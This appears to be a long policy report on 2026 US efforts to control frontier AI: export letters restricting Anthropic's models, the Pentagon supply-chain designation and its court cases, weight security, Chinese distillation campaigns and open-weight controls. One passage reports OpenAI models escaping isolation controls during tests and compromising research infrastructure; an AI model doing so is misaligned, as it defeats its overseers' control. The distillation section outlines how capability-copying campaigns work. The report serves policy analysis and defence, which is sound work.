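Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It also said that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that if every developer had to recall a product over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

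The government applied that standard to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the same attack more often. The government therefore had some reason to treat the two companies differently, but Lutnick gave no such reason in his letter.

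The commentary also gives a less flattering history of the encryption controls that Michael cited. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated a programmer whose email software had spread abroad. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to lighter controls because it could not contain published mathematics. A hosted model is easier to contain than published code because its provider can switch it off, but that applies only while the best models stay on their makers' computers.

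The four House members who wrote in June included Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican on AI. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

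On 3 August, five Democratic senators argued in a letter that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available next week may choose a Chinese one (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer roughly doubled after the June shutdown. Share prices can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. The risk is still plausible for a bank or hospital that builds a model into its daily work, because replacing the model overnight is difficult.

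### Between inaction and shutdown

The settlement suggests that narrower measures were possible. Commerce could have limited Mythos 5 to named partners from the start, and Anthropic could have sent suspicious requests to an older model while it repaired the classifier. Officials quoted by Axios blamed the choice of a "blunt instrument" on the speed of events and personality clashes.

Export law also gave officials few narrower options. Commerce can forbid an export, allow it or attach conditions to a licence, but it has no obvious power under that law to order a company to repair a product for its American customers. The threat of keeping the model offline gave officials leverage to ask for the repair. The five senators wanted to know what legal authority officials had for such requests and whether they were keeping proper records of them.

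Mayer Brown suggests a remedy within existing law. BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on its regular control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know the threshold. This would solve the problem of secret, company-specific rules, but it would still be unclear whether remote access is an export.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI with emergency powers proportionate to the problem. He argues that even if the government's evidence was sound, the government needed a trusted way to check one company's claims about another's product. Amazon illustrates the difficulty, since it invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models.

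Choosing a proportionate response to a bypass requires a way to measure its severity. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others can find it. A bypass that lets a skilled tester find flaws that older models also find would score low on the first measure, and a repair within days might be enough. A single prompt that circulates online and helps amateurs attack many kinds of system would score high on all four, and could justify taking the model offline immediately.

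Amazon's report belongs near the bottom of that scale by Anthropic's account and near the top by Sacks's. A common scale would at least show which measure they disagree about, but someone other than the developer would still have to do the scoring, and CAISI has the staff to do it. The senators asked whether independent experts could also take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what legal authority.

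The senators also asked what recourse a restricted company has, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and reconsideration or appeal. These protections take time that an official facing a spreading bypass lacks, and the senators asked what standards apply to emergency action. An emergency order could take effect immediately and give the company a hearing afterwards, but Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice" and set no deadline for Commerce to justify it.

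## The Defense Department as customer: the supply-chain dispute with Anthropic

Three months before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, the Defense Department barred them from its systems as a risk to national security. The dispute was about a contract, but it matters for non-proliferation because the department both buys AI companies' models and, through the NSA, decides which models are dangerous enough to need special handling.

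### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The order also says that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model.

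In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, limiting Claude to lawful uses would not rule out such surveillance.

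The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to use military tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, under which he could declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

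Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth signed formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 3 March. They were the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). He relied on two statutes, and different courts review designations under each, so Anthropic sued twice.

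| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court reads it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
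| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Set aside; an appeal was expected | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The department's assessment of the risk Anthropic posed was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's regulation requires the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had moved this work to his office, but he was also the official negotiating the contract with Amodei. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that his writing the assessment broke the department's rules.

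Michael's memo cited Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its possible ability to disable Claude during a military operation. It also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

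The main technical question was what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a copy of Claude on the department's systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The department no longer disputed this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that this risk was not urgent because the department chooses when to install new versions. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

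The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to future versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". It will need new models, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that "manipulate" covers deception and not "honest and upfront" enforcement of contract terms, because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage".

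The two rulings are compatible as readings of different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they conflict over the government's motive. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

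On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the department didn't believe its own warning about sabotage. The email also fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the department mainly wanted the contract term. But if signing a contract could have resolved the dispute, the designation was partly a bargaining tool, and the email is weak support for the claim that Claude itself was dangerous.

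Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

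### Which agencies lost Claude and which kept it

Agencies with no part in the dispute began to comply with Trump's order within hours. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Treasury, the federal personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stopped using Claude or refused to use it. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and several Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products.

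The NNSA told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. In its account, the court does not say whether the pause affected the nuclear classifier that the agency and Anthropic had built together, but Trump's announcement made no exception for safety research.

Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Civilian agencies could then use Claude again, although she didn't require them to. Her case did not include the designation under the 2018 law, which the D.C. Circuit refused to pause on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that this designation still blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

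By then the government had a new reason to want Anthropic's help. The company announced Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. Amodei discussed possible cooperation with White House officials on 17 April. Lin cites news reports from that month that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just excluded the company.

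Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute", according to a June Nextgov/FCW headline that appears alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The export-control letter of 12 June also interrupted access to that model, so the two causes are hard to separate. In August the NSA was reportedly still using versions of Mythos, although the department's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products by about the start of September. It is unclear whether the NSA had a formal exemption.

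The designation applies to what the government buys, so it did nothing to keep Claude from foreign governments or criminals. Together with the President's order, it stopped several agencies that work on non-proliferation from using the American model, at least for a time.

### NSPM-11 and the eight new suppliers

In June Trump made the department's approach to suppliers a general policy with NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. It tells the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agency heads can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which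 ends the contract without finding fault.

One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the government is using. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds "without prior approval", so suppliers can still deliver approved updates. Based on Lin's findings, Claude already met this standard, because Anthropic could not access deployed copies.

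Neither the law firm's summary nor the White House's describes a waiver for an agency that can't manage without a supplier. But the memorandum's wording leaves some room, because the duty applies "to the maximum extent permissible by law" and an agency head could decide that one refusal isn't a repeated pattern. Crowell & Moring interprets the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

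In his commentary with Michael Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, also connects the clause to the Anthropic dispute. He thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses should be allowed. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. That would partly address Amodei's concern, but only if Congress also updated the law on what counts as unlawful.

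The department had meanwhile found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House summary does not name the eight, but the designation then in force shut Anthropic out of such work. It also blames Biden's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". With eight suppliers, the department can more easily do without any one of them, which also makes a threat to end a contract more believable. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asked how the country would benefit from giving up a leading AI company's talent and technology (Nguyen and Horowitz).

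NSPM-11 also directs the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help "willing" companies protect advanced models. The agencies would share intelligence on threats, run joint attack exercises, help vet staff and strengthen data centres. A company that accepts would let the government examine its weaknesses, and one of the departments involved may also be its customer.

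### The best case for each side

The department's case is strongest in wartime. A commander who relies on Claude can't wait for a company to decide whether an operation falls within its terms. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military planner could reasonably regard it as a weakness. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A president is also accountable to voters in a way that Amodei is not.

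Anthropic's best argument is that the department could simply stop buying Claude. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company had been open about its limits, the department had worked under them for two years, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. A developer also knows its model's failures better than a new customer does, so even an official who rejects the contract term should still consider a warning that Claude isn't ready to control weapons.

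These positions don't conflict over whether the department must buy from Anthropic. Lin agreed that the department may choose its own vendors, and Anthropic didn't claim a right to be one. The department's argument also supports keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, since a contractor using Claude can introduce the same uncertainty. The argument gives little support to Trump's order to agencies with no military role, and none to Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no statutory authority to impose.

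### Whether companies now share less

The government's tests of dangerous capabilities are voluntary, so they depend on companies sharing information they could withhold. A company may share less if officials can use the information against it as a supplier.

The litigation shows how this could happen. Government lawyers cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. The lawyers also relied on the executive's question about the operation abroad. Both matters began as routine contacts between a supplier and its customers.

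The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to the concern. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users. Yet training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a basic safeguard against misuse. A supplier could conclude that it should keep quiet about such restrictions, or build fewer of them into models for government customers.

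Several groups have said they fear such effects. Trade associations told Lin that their members might face similar penalties without any findings or hearing. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chilling effect on professional debate about misuse. After the September ruling, the technology trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors faced greater uncertainty. The trade associations and employees were supporting Anthropic in court, and none of these groups is known to have identified a company that withheld a test result.

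However, the designation didn't stop companies from telling the government about the most important new capabilities of 2026. Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos a month after the designation and later gave government partners access. Three more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and Anthropic promised closer cooperation after the June export-control letter.

Even so, Anthropic had unusual reasons to cooperate. It wanted to win back government business, and it estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. There is fairly good evidence that cooperation continued but little evidence of how candid it was, because outsiders can't see what a company leaves out of a briefing. If the company did become less candid, it would probably first hold back smaller things, such as early signs of a flaw it hadn't yet confirmed.

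### Whether the department protects its suppliers

A department that relies on a model might hesitate to restrict the company that makes it. Some evidence from February and March shows that the Defense Department relied on Claude. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and considered forcing Anthropic to supply it. He then called the company a security risk while requiring it to keep serving the department for up to six months. The delay could reflect an ordinary need for continuity, but it is hard to reconcile with fear of imminent sabotage.

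The department's dependence on Claude did not protect Anthropic. The department excluded the company even though department staff used Claude, and Michael later defended the June export controls. These cases are a poor test of the theory because Anthropic was already out of favour. A better test would be how the department responded to a dangerous flaw in a model from one of the eight companies on the classified networks.

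The closest comparison so far is OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon in February. OpenAI received no export-control letter in June, but its model had scored lower than Anthropic's in a hacking test, and officials still asked it to limit GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that the Defense Department has opposed a restriction to protect a supplier. That risk is plausible, however, and will probably grow as the military builds these companies' models into its classified work.

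### Relations in late 2026

Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, Stan reports. Anthropic says it remains confident in its legal position. According to Bot Mutiny, the designation under the 2018 law has no end date unless the D.C. Circuit rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, and WIRED expects years of appeals over both rulings.

Michael's position makes the coordination problem harder. He negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the assessment that justified excluding it. As a vice chair of the new White House task force, he is now also responsible for the government's relations with AI companies and for how they report incidents. A developer that discovers its model has done something dangerous would report it through a system run by an official whose department may also be the developer's customer.

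## Theft, copying and open release of models: what falls to the companies

The government depends on an AI company to keep its models from leaking, even if it stops buying from that company. The company stores the weights, sees what its customers ask and decides whether to release them publicly. The company acts first, though agencies can help with all of this and punish some offenders afterwards.

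### Guarding the weights

AI companies describe their defences only in general terms, because the details would help a thief. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls protecting its most capable model. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, and employees' computers ran only approved software. The company had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

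That last control relies on the weights being a large file. A thief who can send out ten gigabits a second could copy two terabytes of weights in less than half an hour. At ten megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the security staff much longer to notice.

Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. IFP concluded from the leading companies' public commitments that the companies did not plan to secure their systems robustly.

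According to IFP, companies spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm if a foreign government gets into their systems, and because a company that spends heavily can fall behind competitors that don't. The research organisation RAND also names competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments. A legal requirement would remove this competitive disadvantage because it would bind every company. This may be one reason OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

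In the July 2026 tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. A developer therefore has to protect its weights from the models it is testing, as well as from outsiders and employees.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies on this work. The NSA works through its AI Security Center. The agencies can support security research that companies cannot do alone, and give the kind of technical help that defence contractors receive. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must also meet the Defense Department's security rules, but NSPM-11 sets no such rules for AI companies in general. The baseline security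 practices it orders are for the agencies' own AI.

The memorandum also allows the government to help a company it has stopped buying from. An agency that would otherwise have to end a contract can grant an exception of up to one year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the possible grounds. This could matter for Anthropic, whose model weights are valuable to thieves whether or not the Pentagon uses Claude.

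*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The case for this is strongest when the threat is a foreign intelligence service. A company can limit its outgoing data, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's messages or run a full background check on a new engineer.

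Making the government responsible for laboratory security would also have drawbacks. Companies would have to show their weaknesses to officials who may also be their customers, and strict vetting could drive out foreign researchers. If the government could only offer help, it would take the blame for a theft at a company that had declined that help. It would therefore probably need to set minimum standards as well as provide assistance.

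### Copying a model through ordinary questions

A developer can distill a strong model without a break-in, by sending it large numbers of questions, collecting the answers and training a weaker model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors that do it secretly, in breach of the provider's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a distillation campaign works. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer buys access from a reseller that runs a network of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying among other customers' requests.

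The developer then writes prompts aimed at one skill, such as programming, and sends thousands of variations. It can train its model directly on the answers. It can also have Claude grade the model's work and use the grades as the reward in further training. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it both the steps and the results to train on.

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed three campaigns to Chinese companies:

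| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and coordinating several tools |

The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts and averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could reach in normal work. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing and repeated prompts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

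Anthropic has a stake in this issue, since it competes with these companies and supports chip controls. But other American developers reported similar behaviour. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Google also made a disclosure, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

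It is much less clear how much this copying contributed to the Chinese models. Just Security notes that the public record doesn't show how heavily any particular laboratory relies on distillation. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, so those figures alone can't explain its success.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. That is true, but the company also says that copying a capability costs a fraction of what developing it does. A rival with few chips therefore has good reason to copy, and chip controls can slow the copying but not remove the incentive.

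### The government's response to distillation

In a memo on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The office named no company. It promised to give American developers information about the attackers and their methods, help developers coordinate, and consider ways of holding the attackers accountable.

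The State Department was more specific. According to Just Security, it reportedly told diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. Other governments matter because many of the resellers and their accounts may be outside both China and the United States.

In July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). By then, Fable had been available to the public for only about three days in June and three weeks in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them. Kratsios may have evidence that he did not publish.

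Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration was trying to punish covert copying without discouraging ordinary distillation or open-weight models, which many American companies rely on. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were copied from his company's.

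Commerce's export blacklist was the most direct way to punish the Chinese laboratories involved, but the department seems to have been slow to use it. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to list them. A likely reason is the truce with Beijing, which probably discouraged new listings in general.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies behind these copying campaigns and those that supply the fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would then publish a list of them. A committee of the agencies that manage the blacklist would vote on whether to add each company, and the President could freeze the companies' property but wouldn't have to. Just Security argues that this discretion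 is useful in bargaining, because Washington can offer to withhold sanctions if the copying stops.

Critics think the definition of the offence is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). A researcher who collected 5,000 of Claude's answers to study political bias might break a term without deceiving anyone. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that no company is listed solely because its competitors accused it.

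These changes would make the bill stronger as well as fairer. Anthropic's account describes fraud and systematic extraction, so a narrower definition should still cover the campaigns that prompted the bill. Published evidence would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss.

In November, Hansen was still calling for Congress to pass the bill. A second, bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance for companies and bring the industry together on cyber defence, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

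The companies' own safeguards may have achieved more than threats of sanctions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. The same source said Commerce's November rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computers abroad.

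Limited evidence suggests that company defences and government chip controls can reinforce each other, but neither has stopped Z.ai from making progress. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models roughly three to four times its size.

### Whether competitors may warn each other

A reseller that loses its accounts at Anthropic can try OpenAI the same day. If Anthropic shares the payment details and network addresses of suspicious accounts, OpenAI can check its own customers for matches. But antitrust law discourages competitors from exchanging information about customers or agreeing whom to refuse, because such cooperation can also hide a cartel.

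The companies already share some information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and that other companies' observations helped it identify the Chinese campaigns. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared about distillation.

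A Just Security article predicts that narrow warnings would survive a legal challenge. A court would normally weigh their benefits against any harm to competition, and a list of fraudulent accounts contains no pricing information. But a company's lawyers have to make this judgement case by case, and a cautious lawyer may advise waiting while the copying continues.

The government has addressed similar doubt before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress put similar protection into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute, the author's organisation, has asked the two agencies for a statement on distillation and wants Congress to follow with a statute.

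The 2015 Act may not settle the question, because it excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms. Using fraudulent accounts or stolen access goes beyond such a breach, but the case is harder when a developer buys access from a reseller and asks ordinary questions. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

A statement from the agencies would be the quickest remedy and would take little effort. It could protect the exchange of account details, attack methods and technical warnings, while the normal rules would still cover prices, product plans and joint decisions about legitimate customers. The FTC's chairman now co-leads the White House task force on AI, so one of the two agencies has a direct interest in making the companies' cooperation work.

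### What export law can do about open weights

Distillation is harder to contain when the copier publishes its model. Anthropic can close a fraudulent account, but it can't remove a capability that an open-weight model has already learned from Claude. Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese laboratories then use published methods and open-weight releases to adopt what the first one extracted. Sanctions on the first laboratory don't easily reach the others.

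Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One chokepoint is before publication, when officials could send an American developer an is-informed letter. They would have a better legal argument than they had for restricting access to Fable, because the weights themselves are technology. After publication, the export regulations generally no longer apply, because they exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain.

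Chips are a second possible chokepoint, but restricting them works better against training than against use. A model the size of GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of about ten Nvidia H100 chips. The November rule on rented computing power starts at about 760 H100s, so it could slow the training of the next large model without stopping a small group from running an existing one.

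Blacklisting the developer is even less effective against open weights, because people could still download Kimi even if Moonshot were limited in what it could buy. Financial sanctions could go further, but Just Security warns that they would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open models.

Any rule that required permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people can't read billions of numbers the way they read a program, and most users download them to run the model. But researchers also study published weights and share modified versions, which looks more like scientific exchange.

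In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. When a government requires a licence for speech, American courts usually expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A licensing system for weights could include all three and still let the government stop a dangerous release. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor template because it applied until further notice and set no technical standard.

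### The appeal of Chinese open models

American rules on publication would also leave foreign developers free to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the June letter, advertising it as a model that any company could download and run itself. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". An article in Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to American policy, which may be true of their timing and advertising. The letter gave Z.ai a sales argument but no new capability, since the company can't have trained the model overnight.

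American companies increasingly choose Chinese models such as Kimi, partly because they are cheaper, Axios reports. The government has begun to treat these models as a security problem. The defence act of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and seven senators asked Commerce to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the costly removal of Huawei equipment from American networks, according to Lawfare.

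The comparison with Huawei has limits. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to China. The model could still have hidden flaws or give biased answers, so testing it before use is sensible. But removing Chinese models from American offices doesn't stop a criminal from downloading them elsewhere and using their capabilities.

A test that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published in July is more useful evidence about that danger. They found that Kimi K3's hacking ability was significantly below that of other frontier models. It was a rare public result from CAISI after the June halt to its own reviews. If Moonshot did copy Fable, the copying evidently did not transfer all of Fable's skill. Fable's safeguards may have helped, since a copier cannot learn from an attack that the model refuses to write.

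The result is reassuring, but it covers only one model in one month. Other developers can train Kimi further, and the next Chinese release may be stronger. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes controls on American open models. The case against controls is strong when a similar Chinese model is already available, but weaker for an American model well ahead of any published model, because its release would give everyone a capability they could not get elsewhere.

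### Project Glasswing and a company's power to withhold

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing. It later announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability, decided that general release was too dangerous, chose who could have access and enforced the decision by refusing everyone else. No law required it to do any of this. In most cases of non-proliferation, several agencies would share those tasks.

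Anthropic had a good practical reason to act alone. It knew what the model could do before anyone else did, and it could withhold access without a regulation or court order. The government had no working framework for such a release until August. By acting in April, Anthropic gave the first partners about nine weeks to look for flaws before it released Fable to the public.

Sceptics saw the announcement as a sales technique. Techdirt, a technology blog, said it was either extraordinary marketing hype or appropriate caution, and probably something in between. People in the industry had told its author that the tool was good and useful, but "not magical". A company can sincerely fear misuse and also benefit when customers hear that its product is too powerful to sell, so an outside test is better evidence than the company's own description.

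*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects more broadly that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies publish common hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and that independent examiners work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. Under such a system, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos Preview in April, but outsiders could have checked its reasons, and a less careful developer with an equally capable model would have had to withhold it too.

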